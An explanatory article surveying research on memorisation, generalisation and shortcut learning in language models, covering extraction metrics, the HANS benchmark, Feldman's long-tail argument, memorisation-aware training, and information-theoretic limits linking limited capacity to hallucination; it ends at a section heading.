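# Shortcut learning and the balance between memorisation and generalisation in language models

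## What do memorisation, generalisation and shortcut learning mean in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of memorisation in these models, divides their training into three stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each token in web pages, books and other documents from the tokens before it. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with prompts and example responses. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to favour answers that human raters prefer. The model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone after training.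 Anything else has to come from its context, which is the text it receives when used, including the question and any documents.

Predicting text well takes both rules and facts. A network does better to learn how to add than to store every possible sum, but it probably has to store the name of the capital of France (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026, *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*). Forming the past tense of English verbs takes both, since "jump" becomes "jumped" by rule, but a learner has to know that "go" becomes "went". Ordinary training text doesn't label which is which. A sum and a birthday have the same format, and the same procedure adjusts the same weights for both.

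Generalisation means applying a pattern learned from training items to cases not seen in training. Memorisation means keeping information about particular training items that no general rule would supply. A birthday is an atomic fact, meaning that a model cannot work it out from other facts or rules and has to store it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one true date among 365 candidates, and knowing how birthdays work does not narrow down the candidates. Hartmann and colleagues describe memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, and concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two.

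### Three senses of memorisation

Researchers also use the word in narrower senses, and a text can count as memorised in one of them and not in another.

The most literal form of memorisation is word-for-word recitation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable if it follows some prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string by always picking the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

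Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how probable a recitation is. They took 50 tokens of a book and computed the chance that a model would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

A product of per-token probabilities like this is tiny unless the model is nearly certain at every step. Even at 90% per token the result is only about 0.5%, so the chosen threshold of 0.1% is stricter than it looks. Across 14 models with public weights and 200 books, most models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from the first few words of its first chapter. Prompting with a prefix is still the common test, although *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) shows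 that the result for borderline passages can change with the text before the prefix.

Recitation leaves open whether any particular document mattered. A model may complete a famous speech because thousands of pages carry it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore compared models that had seen a document $x$ with models that had not:

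$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The researchers trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that seeing the article raised accuracy on it by 28 percentage points. A stock-options notice that a website reissues with new company names scored 0.04, because models trained without it could learn the template from its near-copies. Duplication therefore lowers a text's counterfactual score even though it makes the text easier to recite. The method needs hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models.

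In arguments about reasoning, "memorised" usually has another sense, which is that a model solves a familiar problem but fails when the problem is altered. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear example from earlier work. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the general method for undoing a shift of 3 also works for a shift of 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others. Similarly, according to the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, when researchers rewrite a well-known brainteaser to make it much simpler, models often still give the answer pattern of the original.

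The same suspicion applies to published tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes work in which researchers hid some of the answer options in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Leading commercial models reconstructed the hidden options far more often than expected by chance. This suggests contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions or near-copies of them.

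### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The paper separates the rules that fit a network's training examples by where else they work. Overfitted rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts and the intended rule both work on new examples from the same source, which is all that most benchmarks test. When the examples come from a different source, shortcuts fail and the intended rule still works.

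Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network passed a test on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed. It had learned to use location. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over location.

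The standard example in language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but it will then also wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

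McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, around such cases. They ran it on four models that they had trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. One of them, BERT, was then the state of the art and scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS cases where the heuristics mislead, the models mostly scored below 10%, with chance at 50%. The training data explains why the models relied on the heuristics, since word overlap pointed to the right label in 2,158 MNLI pairs and to the wrong one in only 261. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that this imbalance may have arisen because the workers who wrote the pairs reused the premise's words to save effort.

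*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews what was already a body of research on finding, explaining and mitigating such behaviour. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) then tested whether chat models, which take their instructions in the prompt, also rely on shortcuts, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* They ran eight models on ShortcutSuite, which covers six shortcuts: three from HANS, plus negation words, the position of irrelevant text, and biblical style. One of the HANS shortcuts is to assume that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it, but "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not entail that the president saw the professor. To test negation, they added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The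 table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Word overlap misleads | Clause misleads | Clause misleads, step-by-step prompt | Negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 97.7 | 47.2 | 58.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 83.8 | 40.2 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 | 40.7 | 34.9 | 25.3 | 52.4 |
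| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 42.2 | 0.8 | 41.7 | 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 96.2 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 38.1 |

GPT-4 did not make the word-overlap error that had made BERT fail, but its score fell by 31 points when the text contained an irrelevant negation. It also predicted "contradiction" more often on those items, which is consistent with a shortcut from negation words to that label. Some of the loss may be due to distraction, because repeating a phrase without negation, such as "red is red", five times lowered its score by 18 points.

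Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking a model to reason step by step notably reduces its reliance on shortcuts. But in their own results for the misleading clauses, five of the eight models improved and three got worse, Mistral-7B by more than 17 points.

A model can also score low on misleading items because it favours one answer regardless of the input. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS item and scored barely above the 33% that a constant answer would get on ordinary pairs, so it was probably not relying on word overlap. LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "entailment" to almost every HANS item but scored 58% on ordinary pairs, so a shortcut is a more convincing explanation for that model.

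All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The tendency to take shortcuts is easy to recreate, though. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that learned to calculate expressions such as (a − b) × c modulo 38 while writing down the intermediate step. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever a − b is even. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping the intermediate step when prompts contained values like these.

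### A hypothesis with two directions

The word-overlap rule applies even to sentence pairs that nobody has written yet, so it is a generalisation, though a wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks with shortcuts do generalise, but not "in the intended direction". Whether a model memorises or generalises is therefore a separate question from whether what it learns is good. Memorising the capital of France, for example, is desirable. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), classical learning theory long treated memorisation as a sign that a model was fitting noise, but theorists have since proved that some tasks require memorisation.

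Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) counts answer memorisation among "reasoning shortcuts". It seems clearer to call the stored answer to a puzzle a memory, and the habit of giving that answer to anything resembling the puzzle a shortcut.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) says the fundamental challenge for language models is to balance generalising patterns with staying faithful to the training data. It hypothesises that many of their errors come from leaning too far towards one or the other.

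A model may extend a pattern when it should have recalled a fact. Farné and colleagues give the example of a reference to a nonexistent paper attributed to Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. References have a regular form, and a model that has learned the form can fill it in without having stored any such paper. Xu and colleagues describe errors like this as "unwanted generalization", in which the model's confidence in facts it has seen extends to plausible falsehoods it has not seen. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the given text. A hallucination that is false about the world, like this reference, is an invented fact.

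A model may also recall something familiar when it should read or reason. Song and colleagues give the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99". Asked how Gates relates to Microsoft in that sentence, a model may answer "founder". Gates did found Microsoft, but the sentence only describes him as a visitor.

A two-sided hypothesis can fit any error, because someone can always say afterwards that the model memorised too much or too little. There are also more ordinary explanations to rule out, especially that the model never learned the fact or skill.

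### Three tests

One test is whether the model has the needed fact or skill when asked separately. If it does not, the error comes from that gap and not from the balance between memorisation and generalisation. BERT got every simple swap of subject and object in HANS wrong, but it probably passes this test, because earlier work had found it strong on subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a correct answer can come from inference instead of a stored fact. A model that has read that A is a student of B, and that B is a professor at some university, can name A's university without ever having stored it. A wrong answer also does not prove that the knowledge is missing, since another prompt might have produced the right answer.

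*Does the error rate rise with the frequency of the competing pattern in training?* The eight-to-one imbalance in MNLI makes it unsurprising that a model would learn the overlap rule, but a single ratio cannot show that errors rise as the pattern becomes more common. The cipher scores are stronger evidence because they cover both common and rare shifts. However, these shifts differ in how often the correct procedure appears in training, and the frequency of the competing pattern is still unknown. Developers of commercial models do not always disclose their training data, so outsiders often have to estimate such frequencies.

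One way to test a suspected shortcut is to intervene on its supposed cause and see whether the error disappears. Some researchers change the network's activations or weights, while McCoy and colleagues changed the training data. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and the retrained models generally did very well on HANS. Since the models might have memorised the sentence templates, the researchers also withheld some types of sentence from training and tested the models on those. BERT handled some of these. But when the researchers withheld passive sentences that entail their hypotheses and kept those that do not, BERT scored 0% on the withheld sentences. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

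## When must a learner memorise, and when does memorising do harm?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that on certain data, a learner can get close to the best possible accuracy only by memorising single examples, including some useless ones. Feldman proposes this to explain why networks memorise when, under classical theory, memorising should make them worse. Networks that classify images or text typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new ones right. Large training sets always contain some mislabelled and very unusual examples, so the networks must have memorised those too.

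### Feldman's long-tail argument

A label such as "bird" covers many kinds of picture, including different species, close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, and researchers call this pattern a long tail. In a training set of $n$ examples, many of the rare kinds appear exactly once.

Suppose a learner has only one example of some kind and cannot work out its label from the rest of the data. Memorising the label will probably help if that kind makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, because more cases like it will appear, but it is practically useless if the kind is far rarer. The learner cannot tell from one example which situation it is in, so it has to memorise the useless labels along with the useful ones.

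A simplified version of one of Feldman's examples shows how much memorising can reduce error. A learner sees 1,000 training examples, each with one of two labels, and knowing the label of one kind of example doesn't help predict another's. Half of all cases come from 500 uncommon kinds, each making up one case in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. On average, about 184 uncommon kinds and 500 very rare kinds appear exactly once in training. A learner that memorises everything gets about 34% of new cases wrong, because it has to guess about kinds it has never seen. A learner that ignores the examples it saw only once gets about 43% wrong. Almost all of the difference comes from the 184 uncommon kinds, but the learner can't tell from the data which of the kinds it saw once are uncommon and which are very rare.

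Feldman's theorem puts a general price on not fitting such examples. For a learning algorithm $A$,

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of once-seen examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$. Feldman also works through the case of a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the unavoidable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points. If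 no kinds have a frequency near $1/n$, not fitting such examples adds negligible error.

Even when some labels in the data are wrong, the best policy is to memorise the label on a one-of-a-kind example, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. But when a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

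Fitting an example is not the same as memorising it, since a model may get it right by applying a rule. To measure how much an algorithm $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ in the training set $S$, Feldman uses a score of the same form as Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual score for documents:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

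where $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. Say that 95% of models trained with a certain penguin photo label it "bird", but only 15% of models trained without it do. The score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. For a photo of a sparrow, the figures might be 0.99 and 0.98, which gives a score of 0.01. The models fit both photos but memorise only the penguin.

### Tests on images and text

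The theorem concerns idealised data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the same effect in real photographs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, each on a random 70% of the images, because retraining repeatedly without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. Zhang and colleagues later took the same approach with documents.

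About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The gap is modest, but it would be surprising if memorised images were mostly junk.

The theory also predicts that memorising a training image should help with particular new images of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image noticeably raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, removing the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the paired test images.

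In the pairs with the strongest influence, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos, which is closer to contamination than to knowledge of a rare kind. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sets.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) reports a similar test on text, using DistilBERT, a small language model. On film reviews, removing the 30% of training examples with the highest memorisation scores lowered the model's score by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The most memorised reviews tended to mix positive and negative language, such as one that called a film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". In a set of inference problems, one of the most memorised items required knowing that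 an iPod is an mp3 player, a fact that no general rule would supply and a pair of terms that occurred only once in the training data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) points out that Feldman's theorem gives only a lower bound on error. The theorem shows what a learner loses by not memorising, but does not guarantee that memorising will produce good results. Its conclusion also depends on each class containing many distinct kinds of example. If a class is a single noisy cluster, memorising its odd members is unnecessary. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far such proofs apply to more typical datasets.

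### When fitting noise does no harm

A model can memorise something useless without damaging the rest of what it has learned, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives an intuitive picture in which the model learns the common structure, memorises the oddities, and uses the common structure for any new input that is not too close to a memorised one. Any damage is therefore limited to inputs close to the memorised ones.

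In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show that the strength of irrelevant inputs can affect whether memorising harms generalisation. They trained models to predict a number from one useful input when the training answers contained random errors. Each example also came with irrelevant random inputs, which a model could use like a fingerprint to recognise that example. With faint fingerprints, the model learned the true curve and used the fingerprints only to fit the errors, so it still predicted well on new inputs. With fingerprints ten times stronger, it relied on them more and learned the curve only partly. With no fingerprints, it could fit the errors only by distorting the curve, and it generalised badly. All three models fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training accuracy alone would not have shown which one generalised well.

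Theorists have found similar transitions in networks closer to language models. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses how the data's signal-to-noise ratio separates harmless from harmful overfitting in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) argues that features learned by memorising noise can help classify rare cases. Models may not store noise separately, since *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that small language models memorised wrong labels by slightly shifting the mechanisms they already used to generalise.

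### How memorising can protect a shortcut

In the main example in Bayat and colleagues' paper, memorising does harm. A model has to tell cows from camels. In 90% of the training photos the cows are on grass and the camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the shape of the animal.

Suppose a model is trained to tell two animals apart using 1,000 photos, 500 of each animal. It first learns to classify them by background, which gets 900 photos right and 100 wrong. What it learns next depends on whether it can memorise. If the photos contain nothing that identifies them individually, the model can fix the 100 errors only by learning the animals' shapes, and it does so. It then classifies new photos correctly too.

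But real photos are full of irrelevant detail, which the model can use to memorise the 100 exceptions one by one. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to how far the probability of its correct label falls short of 1. If the background rule gives each exception's correct label a probability of 10%, the exceptions' combined push towards anything that would correct them, including shape, is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Once the model has memorised them and gives each correct label 99%, the push falls to 100 × 0.01 = 1. The training loss, which measures the remaining error, is then close to zero, and training does almost nothing more to make the model learn about shape.

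The model now gets every training photo right. It scores about 90% on new photos with the same mix of backgrounds, but about 50% when cows and camels appear equally often on grass and sand, because it still relies on the background. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a simple linear model with a very large training set, if the background signal is strong enough and, for the bad outcome, each photo also has enough irrelevant detail.

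Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), makes use of predictions that cannot come from memory. They train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages reliance on shortcuts, and have each network predict the half it has not seen. They then correct these predictions for how often they are right. In the example, an auxiliary network will call a cow on sand a camel. Since 90% of the animals on sand are camels, the corrected probabilities $\bar p$ are 0.9 for camel and 0.1 for cow. While the main model trains, MAT adds their logarithms to its logits, the raw scores $f(x)$ that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

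$$\text{loss} = \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x)),\, y\big)$$

For the cow on sand, this adds −2.3 to the score for "cow" and −0.1 to the score for "camel", which puts "cow" at a disadvantage of 2.2 that the model has to make up. For a cow on grass, "cow" has an advantage of 2.2 instead. The shift already contains everything that the background predicts, so the model gains little by learning the background again, but it does gain by learning shape, which helps with both photos.

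Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on two image datasets with ResNet-50 and two text datasets with BERT. The table compares its results with those of ordinary training, in per cent. The worst group is the combination of label and misleading feature on which a model does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
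|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

MAT improved accuracy on the worst group in all four datasets, but much less on text than on images, and average accuracy fell on three of them. BERT kept some of its weakness to negation words, the misleading feature in MNLI. Two rival methods did better on Waterbirds. These results also relied on group labels to choose the best version of each model. Without such labels, MAT reached only 68.1% on the worst group in CivilComments, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training. In a direct check of memorisation on Waterbirds, ordinary training gave higher scores to birds on the unusual background, while MAT lowered the scores and made them more even. The paper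 leaves large language models to future work.

### Memorised sentences and hallucination in translation

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) made an early attempt to connect memorisation with hallucination. They trained ten small German–English models (42 million parameters) on random parts of a set of 160,000 sentence pairs. They measured how strongly each pair was memorised by how much closer the models came to the reference translation when the pair was in their training data. Then they added a common word to the start of the German sentence and counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. They found hallucinations for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and 1 of 100 random ones.

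This striking result depends heavily on how memorisation is measured. When the researchers counted only exact matches with the reference, the gap shrank to 8 against 4. They also did not intervene on memorisation itself, and the most memorised sentences were strange, for example "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Strangeness could make a sentence both hard to learn and easy to disrupt.

Fitting noise can seriously damage a model's performance in one region of the data without much effect on its average score. In another experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, and the models' scores on an ordinary test set hardly changed. But when the mismatched pairs attached the same 21 English sentences to thousands of unrelated German ones, the German–English model hallucinated on 9 of 21 new German sentences from the same source as the mismatched ones,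 mostly by reproducing an English sentence from training. The model trained without added noise hallucinated on none.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, followed this up by studying distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the translations of a larger "teacher". Students completed memorised translations from only part of the source sentence 57% more often than models of the same size trained on the original data. They also produced 31% more hallucinations in which a phrase keeps repeating, though this varied a lot between languages. Briefly training the teacher on high-quality examples before distillation reduced both problems. Using random examples instead reduced memorisation on average but not the repetitive hallucinations, which suggests that the two have partly separate causes.

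### True exceptions and false ones

Feldman's case and Bayat's differ in whether an available rule would have covered the memorised item. Nothing else in the training data shows that an iPod is an mp3 player, so a model that doesn't memorise this fact will get it wrong. A photo of a cow on sand is an exception only to a rule based on the background, and a model that had learned the animal's shape would not need to memorise the photo.

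Neither the memorisation score nor a low training loss can distinguish true exceptions from false ones. A one-of-a-kind penguin and a cow on sand can both have high memorisation scores, because models trained without them get them wrong. A more informative experiment is to make memorising harder and see what the model does instead. If it finds a rule that also works on new cases, the item was a false exception. If it gets the item wrong, the item was probably a true exception, though the model may have missed a rule that exists.

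Whereas the cow-and-camel model needed to memorise less, a model learning facts about people can need to memorise more. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained language models on data in which certain family names tended to go with certain personal attributes, and the models produced confident hallucinations that followed the correlation. The surname is like the background in the cow-and-camel example, but there is no equivalent of the animal's shape to learn, because a person's attributes are atomic facts that the model has to memorise.

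A learner often has to keep a good rule while memorising a true exception to it. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies this with transitive inference (concluding that A > C from A > B and B > C), adding an exception that breaks the order. A simple model that predicts from similarity to its training examples can learn both the order and the exception. But whether it still applies the order to new pairs depends on how it represents the items. The representation matters much less when there is no exception to memorise.

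## Do facts and rules compete for room in a model?

A language model stores facts and rules in the same weights, which have limited capacity. If the two compete for that capacity, a model might invent facts because it has learned many rules, or reason badly because it has stored many facts. Information theory sets exact limits on what a model with a given amount of memory can do. It is harder to tell whether real models come near those limits, because the limits do not determine how training divides capacity between facts and rules.

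### Telling facts from falsehoods with limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats judging whether a claim is a fact as a membership test. It considers a huge set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date of birth, where only a small random subset is true. The model sees all the true claims in training, then gives any claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Every claim outside the subset counts as false, so the model is never asked about a fact it had no chance to learn, and its only limitation is memory.

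The same problem occurs in Bloom filters, which record a set of items in less space than a full list would take. A Bloom filter correctly identifies every member of the set, but it also misidentifies some non-members as members.

Birthdays show why such mistakes save space. Picking out one date from 365 takes about 8.5 bits. Suppose a model has only 5 bits for each person. It could divide the dates into 32 groups and store each person's group. For each person, it would accept the true date and about 10 of the 364 false ones, because it cannot tell the dates in a group apart. Alternatively, it could store 59% of the birthdays exactly and nothing about the other people.

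The standard penalty for probability estimates is log-loss, which is highest for confident mistakes. If training gives true and false claims equal weight, the first model does best by giving every date in the right group a probability of 97%, for an average log-loss of about 0.07. The second model can do no better than give a probability of 50% to any claim about the people it has forgotten. Its average log-loss is about 0.29, so confidently accepting a few false dates adds much less loss than forgetting people.

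Guo and Li prove that, under log-loss, this kind of solution is the only optimal one when facts are a tiny share of the plausible claims. The best tester gives every fact the same high score. It gives that same score to a fraction $q$ of the false claims, and zero to the rest. The amount of memory determines $q$:

$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

Each extra bit of memory per fact halves the share of false claims that the tester accepts. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects these false claims also rejects all the facts. As the number of possible claims grows, a tester that accepts no false claims needs memory that grows without limit, unless it rejects everything.

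Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The models' scores contained only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When training put more weight on recognising the true strings, the models accepted more false ones. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from 2026, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). All twelve runs were 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

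These models were learning to judge claims, whereas most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token. The two birthday strategies are equally good for next-token prediction, each with an average loss of 3.5 bits per birthday. A model that had stored only the right group would spread its probability over about 11 dates, at roughly 9% each, which looks like uncertainty. The limit on sorting true claims from false ones applies however a model judges them, but the proof that confident error is optimal applies most directly to a model asked to judge a claim.

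### A shared budget for rules and facts

Xu and colleagues reach the same limit by a different route and then add rules. They measure information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If a model's scores carry at most $R$ nats of information per fact and it accepts every true claim, the share $\beta$ of false claims that it accepts is at least

$$\beta \ge e^{-R}$$

This is Guo and Li's formula in other units. A model that is allowed to miss some facts can do better. If it accepts only a share $\alpha$ of them, the limit becomes

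$$\beta \ge \exp\left(-\frac{R + h(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

With 5 nats per fact, the floor is 0.67% for a model that accepts every fact, 0.27% for one that misses a tenth of them and about 0.001% for one that misses half. Abstaining on some facts can therefore lower the floor sharply, but a finished model may not be able to do this. If its scores have the form that Guo and Li prove optimal, all the facts share one score, so the model cannot give up only some of them to get rid of false claims. Training would have to prepare the memory for a stricter tester from the start.

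In the setting with rules, some facts are atomic and others follow from them. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. Xu and colleagues show that the information a model holds about its training data splits exactly into three parts:

$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;K \mid \tilde Z)$$

Here $W$ is the weights, $S$ the training set, $\Theta$ the rules and $B$ the atomic facts. $\tilde Z$ is the list of everything true in this world, and $K$ is the selection from it that appeared in training. The first part is what the model has learned about the rules, the second is its memory of atomic facts, and the third is a record of which true facts happened to be in the training set. That record takes up room but adds no information about what is true.

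All three parts draw on one budget. Let $C$ be the total in nats, $C_{\text{rule}}$ the least that the rules take up, $C_{\text{gen}}$ the least that the record of seen examples takes up, and $n$ the number of atomic facts. For a model that accepts every true atomic fact,

$$\beta \ge \exp\left(-\frac{C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}}}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 atomic facts to store and a budget of 5,000 nats. If the whole budget goes to facts, each gets 5 nats, and the model accepts at least about 0.7% of false claims. If the rules take 2,000 nats, each fact gets 3 and this floor rises to about 5%. If a record of the training examples takes another 1,000, each fact gets 2 and the floor is 13.5%. A model can therefore apply its rules perfectly to new cases and still be bad at telling true atomic facts from false ones.

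Rules can also save room. In one version of Xu and colleagues' experiment, each group of 128 atomic facts implies 4,096 further facts, and a model that has learned the rules doesn't need to store those separately. Rules compete for room only with facts that can't be derived from any rule.

The researchers trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on atomic facts, each written as three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. The training data included all the atomic facts, usually 24,704. To count errors, they set the acceptance threshold just low enough to admit every true fact, then counted the false atomic claims that also passed. They first varied the number of rules while keeping the number of training facts the same. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size with 16 or 256 rules.

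They also varied the share of training facts that followed from rules, from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep errors low, while larger models were less sensitive to the share. Errors fell to zero with enough parameters, but the number required depended on both the number of rules and the mixture.

These results fit the theory, but they don't prove that rules displaced facts. The threshold has to accept both atomic facts and facts that follow from rules. One badly learned rule can therefore lower the threshold and let in false atomic claims, even if the model remembers the atomic facts well. Xu and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and did not measure the three parts of the budget directly.

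### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to describe the data with the trained model's help, and counted the bits saved as stored. As they added data, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

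Other methods give lower figures. An earlier estimate was about 2 bits per parameter, and Guo and Li's small transformers also came close to 2. When Guo and Li fine-tuned models by training only a small set of added weights, the figure was 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. A model can use far less room for a set of facts than its parameter count suggests.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. The models stored details of individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point they stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. One explanation is that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to reuse information across passages, and so learns general rules. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, treat rules and atomic facts as competing for limited capacity. The two accounts are compatible, because reusing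 information saves room when passages have patterns in common, but not when the facts are unrelated, as in a list of birthdays.

### Small models that generalise and large ones that memorise

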